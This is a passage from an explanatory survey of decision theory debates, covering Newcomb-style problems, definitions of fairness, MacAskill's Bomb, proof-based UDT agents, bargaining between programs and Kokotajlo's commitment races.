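- To test acts, hold the prediction constant and vary what people take. Those who take both boxes always get $1,000 more.
- To test theories, give people different theories, let the predictor examine them, and compare the results. One-boxers end up far richer.

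Both experiments measure causal effects. On this account, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem are testing different things, so they don't need different definitions of expected utility.

The test of theories also favours one-boxing when the boxes are transparent, where EDT does as badly as CDT. In the smoking lesion, neither the act nor the theory influences who has the lesion, so both tests favour smoking. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* objects that EDT agents are healthier on average in the smoking lesion, since they are less likely to smoke. Greene's experiment removes this difference, because the lesion is equally common whichever theory people receive.

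Greene's reason for testing decision theories by how well their followers do is that rationality shouldn't be a handicap. If two people have the same goals, abilities and luck, and both have accurate beliefs, it would be odd for the more rational one to do worse. This motivates the test but doesn't prove it right, because a causal theorist can reply that predictors do make rationality a handicap.

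Greene's test also supports taking one box in fewer cases than TDT does. The experiment begins when the agent could first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, the agent's theory can't have influenced it, and Greene says the experiment then tests whatever produced the agent. TDT and FDT still recommend taking one box in that case.

Greene finds a similar limit in a theory by the philosopher Christopher Meacham, which resembles UDT in choosing a complete strategy based on the agent's initial beliefs. In the theory's causal version, the choice depends on how probable it is, given those beliefs, that the prediction has not yet been made. With the usual payoffs and a nearly perfect predictor, the agent takes one box only if that probability is above about 0.001.

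### A definition of fairness

Which theory does best depends on the world it operates in. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* mentions a world in which people burn followers of FDT at the stake, where any other theory would be better. To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. MacAskill complains that they can't say which problems are fair.

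We can make the second requirement exact by calling a problem fair if any two agents with the same policy in it, including any randomizing, get the same average payoff, however they arrive at that policy. Greene's similar condition, which he calls theory-extensionality, requires that the rule for rewards make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses.

Suppose a predictor fines everyone who uses CDT. A CDT agent and a program that always takes both boxes have the same policy but get different amounts, so the problem is unfair. Newcomb's problem is fair, because a TDT agent gets no more than a simple program that always takes one box. Counterfactual mugging is also fair, because an agent's policy includes what it would do if Omega asked for money.

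The words "in the problem" also matter. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a predictor who gives a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing to people who would take one. It treats this as no less fair than Newcomb's problem itself. But the gift depends on behaviour in a different problem, so two people who respond to the offer in the same way can get different amounts. If the gift and Newcomb's problem instead form one larger problem, and the agent knows about both, that problem is fair. FDT then recommends taking both boxes, because the gift is worth far more than the $2,000 at stake in the post's version of Newcomb's problem.

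In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that a causal theorist could call even Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't control. The definition above avoids this dispute by comparing what different agents get, not what each would have gotten by choosing differently. But it doesn't settle whether the average payoff is the right measure. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of situations, regardless of how the agent came to be in them. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents, because taking both transparent boxes always pays more once the agent can see what is in them.

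### Problems built around a TDT agent

A fair problem can still be awkward for a particular theory. In the first case from the LessWrong post *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the problem, whoever the real player is. It fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box.

For a TDT player, C has an arrow to the simulation, so TDT takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The problem is fair by the definition above, because anyone who takes both boxes gets the larger amount. TDT therefore does worse than CDT in a fair problem.

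But suppose TDT recommended taking both boxes. The simulated agent would take both too, Omega would leave the opaque box empty, and TDT and CDT players would each get $1,000. No rival would then do better than TDT, but TDT players would be $999,000 poorer. Doing at least as well as every rival is therefore a poor goal, even for an agent that cares only about money.

A stricter definition of fairness could require every option to be worth the same to every player. Taking both boxes would have left a TDT player with $1,000 but gives a CDT player $1,001,000, so the problem would count as unfair. But the $1,000 figure comes from TDT's own logical counterfactual, and a causal theorist would say that the TDT player could also have had $1,001,000. The stricter definition helps TDT only if we assume that TDT evaluates its options correctly. Excluding every problem that mentions a decision theory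 would go too far, because it would rule out an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who happens to use TDT.

In the second case, the player may take one of ten numbered boxes. Omega runs many simulations of a TDT agent and puts $1,000,000 in the box that the agent is least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered such box if there is a tie. The least likely box can't have a probability above 10%, so TDT can do no better than choose all ten with equal probability, which gives it an average of $100,000. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1. A CDT player who works this out takes box 1 and gets the $1,000,000.

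A variant of TDT might avoid this problem by proving that its decision isn't linked to the simulation. But it would then have no reason to cooperate with ordinary TDT agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Omega could defeat the variant by simulating it instead.

### A problem for every agent

Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, turned this kind of example into a theorem in provability logic. Every modal agent does badly in some fair game where a simple alternative does well. The proof builds a game that pays 0 for whatever the agent outputs in that game and 10 for anything else. The agent always gets 0, while a program that always makes the other move gets 10.

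Fallenstein's matching positive result concerns games whose payoffs provably depend only on the agent's output. In each such game, modal UDT gets the best available payoff if it searches for proofs in a strong enough formal system.

The level-by-level method used earlier for modal agents shows how both results can hold. Take the version of modal UDT that uses PA and tests output a before b, and build the game that defeats it. Then let a second version, which uses PA+1, play the same game:

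| Level | Output of the PA version | Output of the PA+1 version | Payoff to the PA+1 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a | 0 |
| 1 | b | a | 10 |
| 2 | a | a | 0 |
| 3 and above | a | b | 10 |

The PA version outputs a and gets 0. It can't prove that if it outputs b, the payoff is 10, because this is false at level 1, where it outputs b but doesn't get 10. PA+1 excludes level 0, and from level 1 onwards it is true that if the PA+1 version outputs b, the payoff is 10. The PA+1 version therefore finds the proof, outputs b and gets 10.

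In general, the payoff for each output stops changing after some level, and a strong enough system excludes all the earlier levels, so it can prove the payoff of the best output. The strength required depends on the game. For any game of this kind, some version of modal UDT does as well as possible, but someone can build a game that defeats any given version, so no single version is best in every fair game. Greene suspected much the same about decision theories in general. The positive result assumes that the agent can search without limit, as proof-based UDT does with its oracle.

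### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known counterexample, Bomb, does not penalize agents for using a particular theory. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if they take it, while Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right, and her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

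CDT and EDT take Right, while FDT takes Left. To see why FDT differs, suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars. An agent with a policy of taking Left finds a bomb there only if the predictor errs, so the policy loses D/10²⁴ dollars on average, while a policy of taking Right loses about $100. Left is the better policy unless D is more than about 10²⁶. If the agent values its life at $10 million, the average loss from taking Left is a tiny fraction of a cent.

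MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows for certain what state the world is in and what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result. This agent can see the bomb, so the predictor's record no longer matters.

In the comments, Demski answers that, under the problem's own terms, people who would take Left almost never meet the bomb. He compares the objection to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational. He argues that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it, and that one should judge a policy by how it does across everything that could have happened. MacAskill thinks this standard would have people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then learned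 they prefer hummus, would have to choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by the original probabilities is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to like.

That answers the sandwich example, but the comparison with the gambler is weaker, because the gambler can't take back a lost bet, while the agent in Bomb can still take Right and live. FDT's defenders have to say that the agent should still follow the policy that was best beforehand. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, argues that once the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's decision procedure, one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem, and it applies the same idea to Bomb. But a critic can accept this dependence and still deny that it gives the agent any reason to choose the bomb.

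Wei Dai pointed out that MacAskill's story leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so a bomb in Left means the predictor made a mistake. The agent's response to seeing a bomb then doesn't affect the prediction, so UDT takes Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post from July 2026, closes this gap by stipulating that Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

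In that version, an agent who sees the bomb might be the simulation. Dai argues that a selfish agent should take Right anyway, because only a real person has anything to lose. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, since its utilities apply to whole histories of the world and don't mark which person in them is "me". Dai considers this a real problem for UDT as a theory for humans, who plausibly are selfish in this way, but not as a theory for AI, since nobody needs to build an AI with such values.

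*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* gives a variant that doesn't depend on a rare mistake. Everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor wakes a person only if she predicts that the person will cut off their own leg thirty years later for no further benefit. She is right 99.9% of the time. If waking is worth W and losing the leg costs c, a policy of cutting is worth 0.999(W − c) and a policy of refusing is worth 0.001W. FDT therefore recommends cutting if W is slightly larger than c.

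Demski's gambler doesn't help defend this policy, because nearly everyone who follows it wakes up and loses a leg. But the case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a man pays a driver after she has already rescued him. Many people find it reasonable to pay the driver and absurd to cut off the leg. To keep both judgments, they need a reason to treat the cases differently, and it can't be that the benefit has already arrived, because that is true in both.

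### Procreation

In Schwarz's example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

Suppose a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 4, and never existing 0. Let s be the probability that his father's choice was the output of the same function. Under FDT, remaining childless is worth 10(1 − s) and having children is worth 4, so FDT recommends having children if s is above 0.6. A man who follows CDT remains childless and gets 10, even if his father followed FDT.

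The father plays the same part as the simulated agent in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. The FDT son does worse than the CDT son because FDT also had to choose for the father. One reader objected that the comparison is unfair because the two sons face different payoffs. As in the earlier case, this objection holds only if one accepts FDT's account of what would have happened. If CDT had run in the family instead, the father would have remained childless.

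Another reader thought the story was impossible, because the father could have had the same reason for having children only if his own father had also followed FDT, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason. Schwarz replied that the man only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. This reply works even if the man's beliefs are accurate. Suppose 70 of every 100 men in his position have fathers who followed FDT, and none can tell whether his own father did. Each can correctly set s at 0.7, so all of them have children.

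Whether FDT wins in this population depends on whom the average includes. If FDT recommends having children, all 100 men exist and get 4 each. If it recommends staying childless, only 30 exist, and they get 10 each. Staying childless wins by 10 to 4 if the average covers only the men who exist, but having children wins by 4 to 3 if it covers all 100 who could have existed.

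## Weak predictors, bargaining and competing commitments

Most of the predictors discussed so far could reason at least as well as the agent, and most of the games had a single cooperative outcome. TDT and UDT have trouble when either condition fails, even in problems that don't penalize agents for using a particular theory.

### A predictor the agent can outthink

Suppose Omega can spend only a limited time studying the agent's code, while the agent has time to work out Omega's prediction before choosing. Whichever prediction the agent finds, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it takes both. Even a weak predictor can foresee this, so Omega leaves the opaque box empty. An agent too slow to calculate the prediction could have taken one box and gotten $1,000,000. LessWrong writers call this problem "agent simulates predictor".

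orthonormal gives an exact version in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, which he revised in May 2015. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that everything PA proves is true.

- Omega searches proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and leaves it empty if it finds a proof that the agent takes both or finds neither.
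- The agent is a form of proof-based UDT that searches PA without limit. It looks for a proof that one of its options pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first option for which it finds one.

If both systems are sound and Omega's limit is large enough, the agent loses:

1. Omega's search ends after a fixed number of steps, so PA can follow it to the end and prove what Omega puts in the box.
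2. Suppose Omega fills the box. PA then proves "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000". That is the best payoff on the list, so the agent takes both.
3. Suppose Omega leaves the box empty. PA then proves "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000", and the agent finds no proof that an option pays more. It takes both again.
4. ZFC can carry out this reasoning in a short proof. Omega finds the proof and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

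PA also proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0". This follows from what Omega did, whereas the usual kind of spurious conditional would follow from a proof that the agent won't take one box. The chicken rule and the best-first search order therefore don't block it.

A commenter pointed out that PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no reason to trust Omega's proofs and is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one box pays $0 and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000.

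The agent succeeds if it and Omega swap methods, so that the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a limit and Omega searches for proofs in PA without a limit. ZFC then has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. From this the agent can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box, and Omega fills that box. Here too the agent knows a good deal about Omega, but it can't work out the prediction independently of its own choice.

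The original problem is nearly fair in the sense defined earlier, since a simple program that always takes one box gets the million. But an agent that took one box after reasoning too long for Omega to follow would find it empty. So the payoff depends only on the agent's policy as long as Omega can understand the agent.

### Treating calculations as observations

An agent that calculates the prediction learns as much as it would by looking into a transparent box. UDT handles transparent boxes because it chooses a policy before it looks, but it treats only memories and sensory data as observations. The obvious remedy, called logical updatelessness, is to treat the results of calculations the same way. Before calculating the prediction, the agent compares two policies. If it takes one box whatever the result, Omega can prove this and fills the box. If it takes both regardless, it gets $1,000.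 The agent therefore adopts the one-box policy and keeps to it after calculating that the box is full.

A UDT agent has to think long enough to see that Omega's prediction follows its policy, but not so long that it learns the prediction. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a digit of π in place of the coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the trillionth digit should give odd and even a probability of about one half each, so it has the same reason to pay as with the coin. For the first digit, which is 3, paying seems absurd. An agent has to stop paying somewhere between these cases, but UDT's principle doesn't determine where, because an agent's probabilities about arithmetic depend on how long it has already thought.

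Not updating on calculations is therefore a natural extension of UDT, but it requires an extra choice about when the agent fixes its policy. The successor that CDT recommends also has a cutoff, but CDT at least gives a reason for placing it at the moment the agent rewrites itself.

### UDT 1.01

In the forum series *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tries to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. The opening post, *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, starts with how much computation UDT 1.1 requires. An agent that has two acts and sees one of two observations at each of ten steps may have to act after any of 1,023 histories. To follow UDT 1.1, it would have to compare 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

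For any policy, someone can describe an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes all others, so no method of learning does well in every environment, however much computing power it has. Diffractor blames this problem for a decade of slow progress. UDT 1.1 seems to avoid it only because people who describe the theory put all the information about the environment into the prior.

UDT 1.01 considers only environments in which a small change in the probability of an action changes the probabilities of the agent's observations roughly in proportion. The agent can then improve its policy in small steps without comparing all the alternatives. In the example with ten steps, Diffractor's rough formulas imply that describing the environment takes about two million numbers, or about two thousand after a further simplification.

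*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* explains whose beliefs the agent should use when it has learned things its earlier self couldn't plan for:

- For effects on the future, it uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on the past, such as the hitchhiker's rescue, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self whose prospects depend on the decision.
- For effects on other possible histories, such as the heads world in counterfactual mugging, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know which history it was in.

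A fourth term deals with weak predictors. The usual argument for thinking longer assumes that committing to an act now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that act. This fails against an opponent that can see a present commitment but is too weak to predict what the later self will do. The fourth term corrects for cases where the earlier self expected its later self to overlook this extra value of committing early. Diffractor calls it a "fudge factor", but it came out of the derivation unexpectedly, so it is less ad hoc than the name suggests.

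UDT 1.01 also lets the agent abandon an earlier plan if the future effects turn out to matter far more than its earlier self thought. Unlike UDT 1.1, however, it ignores coordination between different histories and accepts a policy that no small change would improve. Diffractor had also not managed to combine it with logical induction. The series index lists five of ten planned posts, with the algorithm planned for the eighth.

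### Two acceptable deals

orthonormal's TDT program insists on its favourite among the deals its opponent would accept. In a footnote, he admits that two such programs with different favourites will fail to agree, even if each would have compromised with a simpler program. Here is a Prisoner's Dilemma with two ways to cooperate, A and B:

| | Y plays A | Y plays B | Y defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 60, 40 | 10, 10 | 10, 70 |
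| X plays B | 10, 10 | 40, 60 | 10, 70 |
| X defects | 70, 10 | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

X selects the rule that answers A with A, because that outcome gives X 60. X then tries to prove that Y will play A against it. X finds no proof because Y insists on B, and Y's check fails for the same reason. Both defect and get 30, although either deal would have given each at least 40.

Löb's theorem doesn't determine which deal the programs reach, because the conditional it starts from has to come from their code. If each program plays A when it finds a proof that the other plays A, both play A. If the code has B in place of A, the same argument proves that both play B.

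Accepting either deal isn't enough either. Suppose X plays A if PA proves that Y plays A, otherwise plays B if PA proves that Y plays B, and otherwise defects. Y does the same but checks B first. The level-by-level method used earlier for modal agents gives:

| Level | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B |
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 and above | Defects | Defects |

They also defect if each checks the other's favourite first. X does better if it accepts only A and looks for its proof in PA+1 while Y stays flexible. Both then settle on A, and X gets 60. If Y instead does the same with B, each gets 30.

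In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a 2023 post by Wei Dai, one reader proposed a bargaining method called infra-Bayesian haggling. Each agent starts by demanding the most it could get and gradually lowers its demand until some group of agents can guarantee what its members ask for. In the game above, two agents that lowered their demands at the same pace could settle on 50 each by tossing a shared coin. If Y lowered its demand faster, X could get 60.

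The reader first claimed that haggling always leads to an efficient outcome, but withdrew the claim in the same discussion. Agents that lower their demands at very different speeds can still both defect in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The speed depends partly on each agent's prior, which the reader considers subjective. Dai found that answer unsatisfying. Haggling can be described without naming a particular game or opponent, but an agent can't work out from expected utility alone how fast to lower its demands.

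### Racing to commit

If stubbornness pays, an agent has a reason to become stubborn before its opponent does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can lead to disaster. His standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. With illustrative payoffs:

| | Y swerves | Y goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| X swerves | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| X goes straight | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

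A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel gets 70, because the other driver's best response is to swerve. Suppose driver X thinks there is a probability c that driver Y has already committed to going straight. If X commits without checking, X expects 70(1 − c). If X waits to find out, X can still swerve and expects 30c + 50(1 − c). Committing is better whenever c is below 0.4. If both drivers commit with probability 0.4, neither can gain by changing that probability, but they crash 16% of the time and average only 42 each.

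The outcome of such a race depends on which agent learns about the other's commitment before making its own, not on which commits first by the clock. Kokotajlo says becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a strong incentive to do it early, before they know much about each other. An agent that thinks longer would make better commitments, but it risks discovering that another agent has already committed.

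A UDT agent avoids crashing into an exact copy of itself because it can see that a policy of always going straight would make both go straight. It can still crash into an opponent that reasons differently enough for the agent to treat their choices as independent. If such an opponent has committed to going straight, a CDT agent that sees this swerves and gets 30, while a UDT agent that has adopted the policy of never swerving gets 0.

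Even agents that only want to resist bullying can end up in conflict. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit to punishing unfair demands but have different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose X and Y divide 100 units, each worth 1 to whoever gets it, but Y has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each player 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives X about 66.7 and Y about 33.3. If X insists on 66.7 and Y on 50, their demands add up to more than the 100 units available.

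Kokotajlo wasn't certain that this is a big problem. He says he resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and that he is glad he couldn't really commit to it.

### Refusing unfair demands

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to threats. Suppose two players can share $10, and one threatens to leave both with nothing unless it gets $6. If the other thinks $5 is fair, it can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The threatening player then expects slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by making the threat. The same policy limits the damage when the players disagree about what is fair. In the example with 100 units, Y would accept X's demand for 66.7 just under 75% of the time, so about a quarter of such negotiations would fail instead of all of them.

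UDT's principle supports part of this, because refusing can lead to a better outcome when the other side predicts the policy and adjusts its demand. But the principle doesn't imply the $5 figure. Against an opponent that always chooses its best response to the policy it predicts, UDT would recommend refusing everything except a split that leaves the opponent almost nothing, so fairness has to be added as a separate assumption. Dai said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general decision theory, even informally, and Yudkowsky agreed that he had no derivation from first principles.

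The policy also doesn't deter an opponent that committed itself without considering how others would respond. Refusing that opponent leaves both sides worse off and doesn't change the demand.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), a post from April 2025, initially argued that an agent could resist such influence by not simulating the other side until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into a disaster.

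Other work tries to make failed bargaining less harmful. One example is a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, which links to *The Commitment Races problem*. A safe Pareto improvement changes the outcome of a conflict so that nobody ends up worse off, however the parties would have bargained. In Chicken, the drivers might replace the crash with a milder collision that leaves each with 20. If they still committed with probability 0.4, each would average 45.2 instead of 42. But if they took advantage of the milder collision, they would commit with probability 2/3 and average only about 36.7. The agents therefore have to keep bargaining as if the crash were as bad as before, which is a further commitment that UDT's formula doesn't contain.

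### Dai's reassessment

By 2023 Dai was unsure "whether UDT is even on the right track". *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists the problems he had been trying to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. They include commitment races, the lack of a working form of logical updatelessness, and problems with logical counterfactuals and selfish values.

Two of Dai's problems concern UDT's assumptions about the agent. UDT treats different ways of estimating one's location among several copies as different preferences, but Dai doesn't know whether this is right or where such preferences would come from. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and use it to reason mathematically about what its decision implies for others. Humans can't do this, and Dai asks how they should reason about correlations between their decisions and those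 of others.

Dai also returned to his earlier example, in which a lone CDT program earns more than the TDT programs it meets. That CDT agent has good reason not to become more like UDT, so he asked why UDT counts as an advance. One reader replied that the example only shows that an agent benefits when others wrongly believe it is like them. Another pointed out that any sensible theory swerves in Chicken against a rock that always goes straight. With the payoffs above, the rock gets 70, while two copies of the theory can average at most 50 each. On this view, no theory can do best against everyone, so the CDT program's success isn't a special defect of UDT. Dai answered that a rock isn't a decision theory that an agent could keep or give up.

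The reader who proposed haggling thought later work supported the intuition behind UDT, but not any of its old formalizations. Dai still considered most of his problems wide open. In the discussion of commitment races, Kokotajlo went further and suggested that there may be no simple rule like CDT, EDT or UDT that does well among many different agents who learn about each other and make commitments. He thought many humans might outperform the best such rule in those conditions, though he hoped he was wrong.
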